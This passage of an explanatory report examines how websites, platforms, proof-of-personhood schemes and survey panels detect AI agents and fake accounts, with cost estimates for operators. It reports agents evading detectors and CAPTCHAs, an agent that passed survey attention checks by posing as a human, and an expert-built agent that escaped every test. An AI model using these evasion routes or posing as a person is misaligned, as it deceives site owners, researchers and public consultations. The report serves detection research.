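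The program classified each visit as coming from a person or from a particular one of the seven agents. On a scale where 1 means no mistakes, it scored 0.999 using behaviour alone and 0.82 using browser details alone.

Older detectors may miss AI agents because they have no category for them. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trained four detectors to classify visitors as people or conventional bots, then tested them on visits by an AI agent. Three mistook 30% to 39% of the agent's visits for human ones. Detectors with a separate category for agents caught all of the agent's visits, even when the researchers gave it pointer movements recorded from real people.

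The detectors may have achieved that perfect result partly by learning to distinguish the tasks, because the people in the data were solving CAPTCHAs while the agent was filling in forms, reading pages and scrolling. The data also covered only one agent, Claude, which controlled Chrome in the same way in all 1,025 visits.

### When most of the accused are human

A detector that flags every visitor catches 100% of agents, but it also falsely accuses every person. Choudhary and colleagues' detector did this when it used one of their measurements alone. A site owner also needs to know what share of flagged visitors are agents, which depends on how many agents visit.

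Suppose a detector catches 95% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of people. If 5% of 20,000 visitors are agents, it flags 950 agents and 190 people, so 83% of the visitors it flags are agents. If only 0.5% are agents, it flags 95 agents and 199 people, so only 32% of the visitors it flags are agents.

In general, if a share p of visitors are agents, and the detector flags a share s of agents and f of people, the share of flagged visitors who are agents is

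sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

The table keeps s at 95% and the number of visitors at 20,000.

| Agents among visitors | False-positive rate | Agents flagged | People flagged | Agents among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 950 | 190 | 83% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 95 | 199 | 32% |
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 95 | 20 | 83% |
| 0.5% | 0.01% | 95 | 2 | 98% |

When agents are rare, reducing false positives helps much more than catching the last few agents. Even if the detector in the second row caught every agent, only 33% of those it flagged would be agents.

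DataDome, a company that sells detection, publishes a false-positive rate of under 0.01%, according to AIMultiple. If its product also caught 95% of agents, it would do as well as the last row. But that rate is the company's own figure, and the University of Bamberg study found a much higher one, with detectors obstructing 7% to 15% of real traffic. If a detector obstructed 7% of people and agents made up 0.5% of traffic, about 15 people would face an obstacle for every agent caught.

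Site owners rarely know what share of their visitors are agents. Fortune (2026) notes that detection systems can count only traffic that identifies itself as automated or matches a known pattern. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* reports that more than 95% of AI-driven traffic in 2025 involved shopping, media or travel, so a hobby forum may see very few agents. The share can also change suddenly. A consultation might receive no automated comments for a month, then a thousand in a day once an operator takes an interest in the proposal.

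Because many flagged visitors may be human, it is usually better to ask them for more evidence than to ban them. If a second check had the same error rates as the first, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, about 90 agents and two people in the second row would fail both. But the mistakes are probably related, since both checks may flag someone who navigates with a screen reader as unusual.

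The second check could be a puzzle. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) discusses a transcript in which one of Anthropic's most powerful models had to pick out the shape that didn't match the others. The model went over the same images for so long that the puzzle expired. One transcript doesn't show how often this happens, and an operator can still buy the answer from a solving service.

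### What websites' defences catch

Detection requires no money or effort from most people. hCaptcha (2026), which sells both puzzles and invisible checks, reports that most visitors assessed by its paid products experience no friction. By contrast, requiring a fee or phone number burdens everyone who joins.

Such checks vary widely in how many agents they catch. Fayolle and colleagues set up websites with different defences and had six agents try to submit a short form on them. Two agents got through every defence with at least one of the AI models tested. A CAPTCHA that required the agent to operate a button stopped most of the others reliably.

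When the researchers combined network and browser evidence themselves, they could tell all six agents from people. Some agents offered modes for avoiding detection, but these often made them easier to spot, partly because the altered browser details were inconsistent. The experiment can't show how many ordinary visitors the method would wrongly flag, because its human visits came from only two laptops.

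In the FP-Agent experiment, Cloudflare's free protection fully blocked only one of the seven agents, probably because that agent identifies itself. The others completed their tasks, although the researchers' program could recognise them from their behaviour alone.

Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* compares five commercial products. The company ran 150 automated sessions against each, split equally among simple scripts, tools that take over a real browser, and AI agents. The tasks included a survey and a sign-up form. Detection rates ranged from 33% to 87%, and products that analysed behaviour did better than those that relied mainly on device and network data.

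Roundtable sells Proof of Human, the product that ranked first. The differences between products may still be real, but the benchmark favours strict detectors because it included no human visitors. A product that flagged every visitor would have scored 100%. The benchmark also counted hCaptcha as successful whenever it showed a puzzle that the agent didn't solve, even though many agents never tried. Only a third of the sessions involved AI agents, so a product could score 33% by catching every simple script and nothing else.

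Many websites could improve their defences by installing a detector. *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 65.3% of 21,491 popular websites let in all ten of DataDome's automated test visitors. DataDome has an interest in finding unprotected websites, but its result fits the other experiments. Operators who use agents with their default settings often face defences that don't check for agents.

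### The price of a good reputation

Ousat and colleagues, who tested the solving services, also tested eight browser agents against four defences, running 20 trials for each combination they tested. Acceptance by reCAPTCHA v3, the most widely used score, was tied more closely to the account's standing than to humanlike behaviour.

Agents submitted the form in 55% to 99% of attempts, depending on the AI model behind them, but every completed attempt passed. The accepted agents scored as high as genuine users, so an owner couldn't keep them out by raising the threshold.

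This means an operator can buy an established account. Unlike a solved CAPTCHA, the account stays useful after one visit, so the operator can spread its cost over many visits. Suppose the account costs $20 and the invented operator makes 0.9 cents per comment. The operator then recovers the cost after about 2,200 comments. The account is a poor purchase if 1% of accounts lose their standing after each comment, but a good one if only 0.01% do. The operator could also use the account on several websites and reach 2,200 comments without posting many on any one of them.

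Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026), in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, found that accounts ready to place advertisements cost much more than ordinary fakes, with the largest gap on YouTube. A score based on account standing may therefore help by making entry more expensive, even though it doesn't show who is using the account. It also gives thieves another reason to steal real people's accounts, and may disadvantage honest newcomers who have no history.

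Ousat and colleagues suggest tying a good score to a particular device and looking for signs that software is operating an otherwise ordinary account. Both would make a good score harder to sell, but would also require websites or detection companies to collect more information about visitors.

### Finding fakes after they join

A platform can keep looking for fake accounts long after they register, when it has much more behaviour to examine. The NATO StratCom COE bought fake engagement in 2025, and five weeks after each purchase, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues checked which of the accounts that had delivered it were still on the platform, to measure how well this later detection works.

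On average, the seven platforms had removed just over half, up from 13% in 2024, 14% in 2022 and 20% in 2021. Bluesky was new to the experiment, but leaving it out would lower the average by less than a percentage point. Removal rates ranged from 4% on TikTok to 96% on VKontakte, a Russian social network.

These removal rates give rough break-even prices for fake accounts. Suppose each account posts one comment a day, earns the operator 0.9 cents from it after other costs, and faces the same chance of removal every day. On X, 82% of the fakes disappeared in five weeks, which implies a removal chance of about 4.8% a day. At that rate, the operator breaks even if each account costs 19 cents.

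| Platform | Accounts removed | Estimated break-even price | Market price of a fake account |
|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 10 cents | 71.5 euro cents |
| X | 82% | 19 cents | 1.3 euro cents |
| YouTube | 55% | 40 cents | 6.7 euro cents |
| Bluesky | 55% | 40 cents | 11.6 euro cents |
| Facebook | 39% | 64 cents | 8.6 euro cents |
| Instagram | 22% | $1.27 | 0.8 euro cents |
| TikTok | 4% | $7.72 | 7.2 euro cents |

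With these invented earnings, the operator would lose money only on VKontakte. X removed most of its fake accounts within weeks, but new ones were cheap enough for the operator to replace them easily. If accounts posted ten comments a day and lasted just as long, the operator would make a small profit even on VKontakte. Detection after entry therefore has to take into account how active an account is as well as how long it has existed.

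Removing an account may not undo what it did. About 70% of the fake engagement on VKontakte was still visible after four weeks, although nearly all the accounts that produced it were gone. On Bluesky, all the fake engagement remained. Officials running a consultation could avoid this by deleting the comments along with the account, provided they found the fakes before they finished counting.

User reports made little difference. When the researchers reported a sample of the fake accounts, no platform removed more than a quarter of them within five days, and X removed only 2.5%. Facebook and Bluesky did better at sign-up, immediately suspending accounts that the researchers had created automatically.

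### Keeping a detector up to date

A detector can improve as it sees more visits, but it can stop working when agents change. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (*Known By Their Actions*, 2026) trained a program to recognise which of 14 AI models was controlling a browser. The program used only the agent's actions and their timing, and scored up to 0.96 on the same scale as before.

When the researchers changed the software that connects the models to the browser, the detection program did little better than guessing. Training it on examples from both kinds of software brought the score back to between 0.74 and 0.81. Random delays between actions also made it less reliable until the researchers trained it on visits with such delays. Retraining took seconds, but someone first had to collect and correctly label new examples.

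Recognising a model is a different problem from telling an agent from a person, and probably a harder one. But the FP-Agent program was also less accurate on unfamiliar tasks. After training on two of the three tasks, its score on the third fell to between 0.63 and 0.80 when it used behaviour alone. When it also used browser details, it scored 0.93 or more. Some of its errors may have been mistaking one agent for another, which wouldn't matter for a human-only forum.

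Unfamiliar agents are a more serious problem, because an owner can't collect examples of an agent that nobody has noticed. To test this, Lugoloobi and colleagues left one model at a time out of their program's training data. The program was usually better than chance at recognising the missing model as unfamiliar, but sometimes worse.

A large detection company can spread the cost of this work over thousands of customers, but a small forum can't, so it has to pay such a company or rely on a free service. Either way, an update to a popular agent could suddenly make the detector worse, even if the update wasn't meant to hide anything.

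Current evidence that detection works is strongest for agents that people use without modification. Wang and colleagues saw no sign that the agents they tested tried to avoid detection by default, and they expect detection to get harder as agents behave more like people. Roundtable acknowledges that its benchmark included no determined attacker. An operator with money at stake has a reason to change whatever gives its agents away, unlike someone who just asks an assistant to fill in a form.

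### An assistant in its user's browser

An assistant that runs in its user's browser shares that person's computer and network connection, and may be signed in to an account with years of ordinary activity. A score that depends heavily on the account's standing will probably be high, which is in one sense correct, because the account does belong to a person.

The remaining signal is the assistant's behaviour. A sudden jump of the pointer or a paragraph that appears all at once might reveal an assistant, but people also paste text, and password managers and dictation software can fill a field instantly. The person and the assistant may also take turns during a visit. If someone reads a discussion for ten minutes and then asks an assistant to write the reply, most of the visit will look human.

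Detection also depends on how long a site can observe a visitor. The FP-Agent program's detection kept improving for about a minute when it used both browser details and behaviour, and for about three minutes when it used behaviour alone. A forum can observe a member for months, but a petition site may have only the ten seconds it takes someone to sign.

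## Can proof of personhood hold each person to one account?

A petition site that asks for proof of personhood has less to check when someone signs, because an issuer has already checked that the signer is a real person with only one credential. The issuer has the harder job of noticing when someone comes back for a second credential, among millions of people it has never met.

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) explains why that job is so hard to avoid. The paper is about peer-to-peer networks, where users' computers store one another's files and no company is in charge. Copying a file to what appear to be ten separate computers doesn't protect it if one attacker runs all ten, because that attacker can delete every copy.

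### Telling strangers apart

In Douceur's model, computers can identify each other only through the messages they exchange. To check whether two names belong to different machines, a computer can set both names a task that one machine couldn't finish twice before the deadline. But the task must be easy enough for the slowest honest computer, so a machine 50 times as powerful can pass under 50 names.

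The tests also have to take place at the same time. Otherwise even a slow computer can pass them one after another and collect any number of names. Letting members vouch for newcomers doesn't solve this. If a newcomer needs only five members to vouch for them, an attacker with five names can add as many more as they like.

Douceur concluded that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under "extreme and unrealistic assumptions" about equal resources and coordination. A trusted issuer can prevent them by giving each participant only one certificate, but *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offered no way to ensure that nobody gets two. In practice, someone has to check by hand or in person, which may be slow and expensive on a large scale. The issuer also has to find and cancel lost or stolen certificates.

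People come closer than computers to meeting Douceur's conditions, because one computer may be a thousand times as fast as another, but nobody can attend two meetings at once. Some designs for proof of personhood use that limit directly, while others rely on an issuer that can recognise a document or eye that has already been used to register.

### Friends and crowds

An operator can freely connect a thousand fake accounts to each other, but connecting one to a real person requires that person's consent, so the fakes form a cluster with few links to everyone else. SybilGuard, a design from the 2000s, limits how many accounts it accepts through each link. BrightID also looks for unique people in an anonymous map of its users' connections.

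These networks need no documents or biometrics, and DiResta considers them the option that best protects privacy. But she warns that they are hard to run on a large scale and may shut out newcomers, dissidents and isolated people. They also rely on friendships taking effort to form, so an agent that can chat pleasantly with thousands of people might gain enough links to defeat the calculation.

Proof of Humanity relies on vouching too. According to *Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum* (2023), applicants upload a video of themselves, an existing member vouches for them, and others then have time to object. Realistic AI video weakens the first step, and Douceur's argument about vouching applies to the second. Applicants also choose when to apply, so one person can try repeatedly. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) treats this as a general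 weakness of schemes that don't check everyone at the same time.

Ford and Strauss (2008), in *An Offline Foundation for Online Accountable Pseudonyms*, had proposed "pseudonym parties" to deal with that weakness. People gather at the same hour, in one place or several, and the organisers close the entrances. Everyone gets one token on the way out, which they can use online without giving a name. Like Friedman and Resnick, they blamed bad behaviour online on disposable identities, not anonymity itself. Someone who loses a token has to wait for the next party.

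In 2017 Maria Borge and colleagues adapted the idea for cryptocurrencies. In their version, organisers film the event so that others can check the count, but attendees may cover their faces. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-of-Identity* (2019) objects that this requires the freedom to assemble, associate and wear a mask, which many countries restrict.

A pseudonym party gives each person in the room only one token, so an operator who wants a thousand tokens needs a thousand people to attend. Those people can still sell their tokens after they leave.

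### Documents and irises

An issuer that accepts government documents can rely on checks the state has already made. *Democratic Value and Money for Decentralized Digital Society* (2020) lists the drawbacks: fake IDs aren't very difficult or expensive to get, everyone has to trust the authority that checks them, and its database is a prime target for hackers. AI has made faking IDs easier. DiResta notes that it can now produce photorealistic pictures of ID documents, which is enough to beat some checks that only ask for an upload.

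A digitally signed document is much harder to fake than a photograph of a document. European Union law requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by December 2026. The wallet must contain identification data unique to each person within that state. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) proposes using these wallets as proof of personhood. A person shows the data to one issuer, which signs a fixed number of tokens without seeing them, much as Friedman and Resnick's intermediary signs a sealed envelope. The person then uses one token for each visit to a website, which shows the site only that some wallet holder is behind the visit.

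Users can still get around the limit on tokens. The issuer counts tokens against a pseudonym that the wallet creates, and the current rules for wallets let a user delete that pseudonym and make another. Someone with several wallets could also get several allowances. Porcelli says fixing this requires changes to the wallets. Even then, the system would exclude people from outside the EU and anyone without a suitable device.

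World, formerly Worldcoin, scans people's irises instead. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded the project. Its scanner, the Orb, photographs a person's face and irises. World turns the iris pattern into a code, confirms that the person hasn't already enrolled, and issues a credential called a World ID.

An iris is harder to fake than a driving licence, but finding duplicates gets harder as more people enrol. With 18 million people on record, a false-match rate of one in a billion comparisons would wrongly turn away 1.8% of new applicants, though World's real error rate may be much lower. Some people have no usable iris, and nobody can replace an iris after its data leaks. According to World's own white paper, quoted in *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024), "determined actors" may be able to fool or compromise the Orb.

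### One credential and many pseudonyms

Once an issuer has checked someone, the person needs a way to prove it without being tracked across the internet. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes that each issuer give each person one credential, and that each service see the holder under a different pseudonym.

In a typical design, the holder's device combines a secret in the credential with the name of the service to produce a pseudonym. The pseudonym is always the same for that service but looks unrelated to the holder's pseudonym on any other. The device also produces a zero-knowledge proof that the pseudonym comes from a valid credential, without revealing which one. If a forum bans a member, they can't return with the same credential, because it would produce the same pseudonym. But the forum can't find out what that member does on a dating site, even if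 the two sites compare records.

Adler and colleagues wanted to make it harder for one person to pose as a crowd. They didn't intend to remove all AI accounts from a service, since many are harmless. A platform could label accounts that have a credential, show their posts to more people, or let users hide accounts without one. A liar could still post, but couldn't easily add a hundred supporters who appear independent.

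Each issuer may give a person only one credential, so someone with credentials from five issuers can have five accounts on a forum that accepts all five. Porcelli generalizes this limit. If issuer i gives each person kᵢ tokens, one person can appear on a site at most k₁ + k₂ + … times in each period, counting every issuer the site accepts. A forum can lower the total by accepting only one issuer, but then that issuer decides who can join.

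A forum also needs the pseudonym. Under the system Porcelli thinks is ready to build, a site can't recognise a returning visitor, so it can't ban anyone for long. Porcelli therefore considers it suitable for reading but not for commenting or voting.

### Idena's paid account holders

All of these designs count credentials, on the assumption that each person will keep their own. Idena, a cryptocurrency network launched in August 2019, tested that assumption.

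Every one to three weeks, all its members went online at the same time and solved six picture puzzles in two minutes. Each puzzle showed photos that told a story in one order and made no sense in another. Members who passed earned newly issued coins and eventually a vote. Bots failed to create fake accounts during the period Ohlhaver and colleagues studied, and only a few unusually quick people could pass the test for two or three accounts.

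This came close to meeting Douceur's conditions. Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues (2020), in *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, judged that Idena provided proof of personhood because AI couldn't solve the tests, but they wondered how long that would last as AI improved.

Idena's first problems came from people. Ohlhaver and colleagues, who include one of the network's founders, found that operators were paying people, whom the researchers call "puppets", to take the tests and hand over control of their accounts. Some puppets never had the secret key to their own account, and others had it but didn't know what it was for. In December 2020, a Russian operator admitted finding more than 500 people to take part or recruit others.

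People needed about 15 minutes to prepare for the test and take it. At the median hourly wages the researchers estimated, that time would have cost an operator 18 cents in Indonesia and 55 cents in Russia, far less than the median reward of $14 per account. By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least 40% of the accounts, and the three largest controlled about 19%, or nearly 3,000 accounts.

To deter members from selling their accounts, Idena locked away a fifth of each member's earnings and closed the account if that money was withdrawn. A buyer always risked the seller taking the money and leaving the account worthless. This seems to have worked, since Ohlhaver and colleagues say it undermined account trading, but operators could still pay people again for each test.

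The network then tried to warn the puppets with on-screen messages during the tests, but few responded. In March 2021 it let operators group accounts openly into pools, hoping to at least make the pooling visible. Running a pool became cheaper, and pools of more than 15 accounts grew from 22% of the network in June 2021 to 61% in May 2022.

Open pooling usefully limited voting power, because each pool got a single vote however many accounts it held. The large pools had 61% of the accounts but only 2.4% of the votes. Their operators accepted this because they were after the money. An operator who wanted to sway a petition would have no reason to declare a pool.

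The 40% figure is partly inferred, because Idena's public records show accounts sending their earnings to the same place at the same time, but not what the people behind them had agreed. Some operators said they were providing a service to willing customers. Ohlhaver and colleagues doubted this because so many accounts had changed hands with hardly any advertising or complaints. They also had photographic evidence that one pool in Egypt used children.

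The case shows that getting a verified account can take as little as a few minutes of someone's time. If a consultation accepted one comment per person, 10,000 comments at 18 cents each would cost an operator $1,800. But the operator would also have to find 10,000 people, and Idena's largest operators seem to have controlled a few thousand accounts at most, even with a generous reward to share. Proof of personhood may therefore prevent an operator from getting a million accounts but do little to prevent them from getting 500.

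### What was for sale as a World ID

Idena's members had to keep taking tests, so an operator had to keep paying them. A credential that lasts for years is a better purchase because the operator can pay for it once. In May 2023 the Chinese outlet BlockBeats reported that people in China, where World didn't operate, were buying iris data from people in Cambodia, Kenya and elsewhere for as little as $30.

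In Gizmodo's *OpenAI Founder’s Worldcoin Reportedly Perpetuates Black Market for Iris Data*, World said the sellers were transferring verified World IDs to other people's apps, not selling iris scans. It said there had been "a few hundred instances" and that it was changing its sign-up process and working on a way for people to recover their IDs. A good recovery process would also make buying riskier, because the seller could take the ID back.

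Nobody seems to have tested what the $30 bought. Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem* notes that BlockBeats didn't make clear whether the scans were genuine or had worked. But World's reply confirms that some IDs were transferred.

The evidence for 2026 is weaker. On 28 April a cryptocurrency investigator known as ZachXBT accused World of exploiting people in poor countries and pointed to a black market in verified accounts. Basu (2026), in *Sam Altman's Crypto Project Worldcoin In Hot Water*, reported the accusation but gave no price for the accounts and no reply from World. Crypto News Navigator's *WLD Scams Are Spiking as Worldcoin Hits Twenty-Five Million Users* reported that websites were offering accounts that had passed the biometric check for as little as 50 cents, but it mentions no test purchase.

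The $30 and 50-cent prices can't be compared directly. Both are the lowest anyone reported, and the goods may have been different. The buyers in 2023 also wanted the free coins that came with an account, and World's coin has since lost about 95% of its peak value.

If 50 cents did buy a working World ID, the ID would cost about twice as much as verifying an account with an American phone number. The invented operator from earlier sections would recover the 50 cents after 56 comments. If the ID cost $30, the operator would need more than 3,300 comments to recover the money.

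A vendor could in principle sell the use of one credential once for each service, as SIM farms do with phone numbers. The services couldn't notice, because each sees a different pseudonym, which also protects honest members from being tracked across services.

World's best defense against the sale of accounts is probably its face check. The app compares a live selfie with the photograph the Orb took, which World says stays on the user's phone. If a service requires this check, a buyer would need the seller's help each time, so the seller would in effect be renting out the account, as with Idena's tests. This raises the price by an amount that depends on how often the service requires the check.

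### Checks that never stop

*Human Challenge Oracle* (Maleki, Sainz and Legarda, 2026) proposes that every account solve a new challenge in every period to remain active. Each challenge must be completed within seconds, and might involve matching a distorted picture, following a moving target or reading a phrase aloud. Each answer works for only one account and one period, so an operator can't stockpile or reuse answers.

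The cost then follows from simple counting. Let s be the number of accounts, m the number of people working for the operator, and τ the number of challenges each person can solve in a period. If software almost never succeeds, the operator can keep at most

s ≤ m × τ

accounts active. Twice as many accounts need twice as many people, in this period and every later one. With a one-time check, the operator pays once and can keep the account for as long as it survives.

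This proves that the total cost rises in proportion to the number of accounts, but not that each account costs much. Suppose each account has to pass a 12-second challenge once a day, at any time. One worker could do 2,400 of them in eight hours. At the 2010 CAPTCHA wage of 30 cents an hour, keeping an account active would cost a tenth of a cent a day, or about 37 cents a year. An honest member would spend 73 minutes a year on the same challenges, or about $24 of their time at $20 an hour.

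The forum could make τ much smaller by challenging everyone at the same moment. The operator would then need nearly one worker for every account, as Idena's operators did. But genuine members would also have to be online at that moment, which is a lot to ask of people on a model train forum.

Maleki and colleagues expect operators to hire people to solve the challenges, and their calculation allows for this. However, they rely on AI continuing to fail the challenges. In their test, 30 people passed 85% to 100% of the challenges, depending on the type, and took 6 to 15 seconds on average. The AI models passed 12% of the picture-matching challenges, 18% of the short reasoning problems and about 0% of the other two types.

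Those scores are a weaker guide to what AI can do than they seem. The models ran through ordinary interfaces with no adjustment for the task, and many of their failures came from answering too slowly. On picture matching they took 18 seconds on average, compared with 6 for people. A faster model could close that gap without being any cleverer. Maleki and colleagues acknowledge this and propose changing the challenges regularly. They also say that sites would need alternatives for people who can't see, hear or move well enough, and an agent's operator would choose whichever alternative was easiest for software.

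### A person behind the agent

None of these methods shows who is typing. Adler and colleagues acknowledged this limitation of their credentials. Porcelli deliberately lets a program spend its user's tokens, and the website can't distinguish the program from the user.

In March 2026, World released a test version of AgentKit, which lets people with a World ID delegate it to their agents. The agent can then prove that a unique person is behind it without revealing who, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. PYMNTS's *World and Coinbase Turn AI Agents Into Trusted Shoppers* quotes World's argument that when websites block automated traffic to keep out abuse, they also block an assistant that is only booking a table.

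Several agents can share one person's World ID. Particle.news' *World Launches AgentKit With Coinbase and Cloudflare’s x402 for Human‑Verified AI Agents* describes how a service can then set limits per person, such as one free trial each. If someone sends 20 agents to claim a free trial, the service can see that they all belong to the same person and grant only one.

This suits a restaurant or a petition, but not a forum that wants to exclude agents. AgentKit could help such a forum a little, since an agent that presents a delegated World ID identifies itself as an agent, and the forum can then reject it. But a member who wants to hide their use of an assistant can log in themselves and let it write.

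A live face check comes closer to showing that a person is present. World now sells one for video calls on Zoom. According to *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026), it compares the Orb's photograph of the participant, a new selfie and images from the call, and puts a "Human" badge on the participant's video if all three match. The badge lasts for 24 hours by default, and an employer can extend that to 30 days. On a written forum, even a check made five minutes before a post would show only that the member was present at the time of the check.

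### The power to say who is a person

An issuer that can limit each person to one account can also stop someone from having an account at all. Under Porcelli's proposal, a state that cancels someone's identification data stops that person from getting new tokens. Tokens the person already has work until the current period ends, but after that the person loses access to every site that requires them. A state that runs the issuer, or can get its records, learns who has tokens and how often they collect more, but it can't see which sites they visit because the issuer signs the tokens without seeing them.

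A dishonest issuer can also invent people by handing out credentials without checking anyone. Every site that trusts it will then admit fakes until somebody notices and removes it from the list of accepted issuers. Accepting several issuers makes each one less powerful and gives honest people more ways in, but it also lets operators get more accounts from each recruit, and the checks are only as strict as those of the least careful issuer.

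Biometric checks can also wrongly exclude people. DiResta cites reports that failures of India's Aadhaar identity system have kept eligible people from receiving food rations and welfare payments. Losing access to a forum is less serious, but a single personhood credential might eventually control access to many services.

Regulators have mostly objected to how World collects its data. Torpey reports that in May 2024 Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered World to stop scanning, calling the collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive". A year later Kenya's High Court ordered World to delete the biometric data it had collected there, because it had offered people coins for their consent. The Philippine privacy regulator issued a cease-and-desist order in October 2025 for much the same reason. Authorities in Spain, Portugal and Indonesia have also acted against the project.

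World's chief product officer, Tiago Sada, replies that people don't have to hand their photographs to Altman or anyone at World, and points to the project's public code. That is a reasonable answer to fears about a central store of photographs, but not to the courts and regulators who found that offering people money made their consent invalid. World may be moving away from payments, since Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof of humanity* reports that its latest plan no longer mentions paying everyone in its currency. If the payments end, people will need another reason to visit an Orb.

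Deletion orders under privacy law also conflict with the limit of one account per person. An issuer can recognise a returning iris only if it keeps something derived from the first scan. Cryptography can reduce what the issuer needs to keep but can't eliminate it. If the issuer deletes every trace, the same person may be able to enrol again.

World has verified about 18 million people by its own count, which Porcelli cites. That is more than most such schemes will ever enroll, but it is only roughly one person in 450 worldwide, so a forum that required an Orb check today would turn away almost everyone it was meant for. Biometric Update's *Tools for Humanity* reported nearly 40 million app users in January 2026, of whom just over 17 million had verified themselves. That gap may widen, because World has now opened its identity app to more than 150 countries and people can use parts of it without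 visiting an Orb, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026).

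## What happened in paid online surveys?

Survey companies recruit their own members, so they can check each one without waiting for a scheme like World's to spread. They also have a strong reason to check, because the operator of an undetected agent with an account profits whenever a survey pays more than the agent costs to run.

Researchers usually buy answers from a panel, a pool of people who have signed up to take surveys. Their findings depend on those answers, so they have counted agents in surveys more carefully than in any other human-only channel.

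### An agent that passes for a respondent

Much of this counting began after November 2025, when the political scientist Sean Westwood published *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025). The paper describes an agent that can take whole surveys by itself. In each run it played a person with an invented age, education, income and home state. Westwood gave it 20 attention checks, which are questions with an obvious right answer, meant to catch people who click without reading. Over 300 runs, it made 10 mistakes on 6,000 checks. When a question asked humans to type one number and AI models another, it always typed the number meant for humans. It also named a suspiciously high share of American state capitals correctly, 74.8%.

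Each survey cost about 5 cents to complete, so one that paid $1.50 would leave a profit of $1.45.

These results show that a model can answer survey questions like a plausible person, but not that it could earn an income from them. To save time, Westwood had the model produce its answers without operating a survey page, so behavioural detectors had nothing to examine in most runs. The agent also took Westwood's own surveys, which required no panel account. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Leib Litman, co-founder of the survey company CloudResearch, compares this to robbing a piggy bank instead of a bank vault. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) add in *Reply to Westwood* that an agent on a real panel must build a credible history and get past checks for coordinated accounts. One of these researchers works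 for the survey company Prolific and another used to advise it.

Even a few agents could matter in a close poll. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 fake answers would have changed which candidate was ahead in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. The average poll had about 1,600 people, so that is between 0.6% and 3.3% of the sample. But the fake answers would all have to favour the same candidate, and an operator who only wants the payments has no reason to arrange that.

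### Two counts of agents

Andrew Gordon and colleagues recruited 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms for *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026). Their main check looks for signs that software is operating the browser. It had correctly identified all 125 test surveys completed by agents and all 124 completed by people, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*

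Other checks did worse in that test (Gordon, 2026, *Authenticity checks*). A strict reCAPTCHA threshold caught 96% of the agents but also flagged 7% of the people. If 1% of respondents were agents, it would flag about seven people for every agent it caught. Puzzles based on visual illusions caught every agent but also flagged 29% of the people.

In the main study, Gordon and colleagues flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and 1% or fewer on every other platform. The flagged Mechanical Turk respondents were probably older scripts that fill in forms without understanding them, rather than modern agents. Their answers were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas three AI chatbots that the researchers ran through the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure.

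In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) found many more suspicious respondents. They tried 12 tests on agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, and kept the five that agents often failed but people rarely did. They then counted respondents on seven platforms as suspicious if they failed at least one of the five.

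| Respondents | Failed the typing test | Failed any of the five tests |
|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk | 37.0% | 41.0% |

### Why the counts differ

A person who copies an answer from a chatbot would pass Gordon and colleagues' check, because a person is still operating the browser, but might fail one of Zhang and colleagues' tests. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that looking up answers or pasting text could explain some failures, but they couldn't measure how often in their in-person sessions, because research assistants were present. People at home who want to finish quickly and get paid probably fail more than 2.4% of the time.

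Counting anyone who fails any of five tests also combines the mistakes of all five. The typing test, which nobody failed in person, flagged three of the 200 Prolific respondents (1.5%), close to Gordon and colleagues' result. The samples were also small, at 76 to 205 people per platform, so the 11.8% for Cint Theorem represents nine respondents.

Gordon and colleagues may also have missed some agents because they recruited people with high approval ratings, whose earlier answers had seemed reliable. This would exclude new accounts and accounts with a bad record, which seem most likely to belong to agents.

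Prolific developed the check, paid for the study and employs Gordon and one of his co-authors. Westwood, who declined an invitation to join the study, objects that outsiders can't examine the check. The check had no misses in 125 tests, but its true miss rate could still be as high as 2.4%, and it could be higher for agents unlike the five tested. But Zhang and colleagues also found the fewest failures on Prolific, where the failure rate was not significantly higher than among people tested in person.

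Both studies found by far the most suspicious respondents on Mechanical Turk. Mechanical Turk closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). Some operators who used it may now try other platforms, so the low rates of suspicious respondents there could rise.

Neither count can include agents that passed every test. To see how likely that was, Zhang and colleagues asked independent experts to build agents that would escape detection. The tests caught all six agents whose designers hadn't seen the survey. They never caught the final version of another agent, whose designer knew the tests and could practise on the survey itself. But that agent took 22.5 minutes on average, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1.

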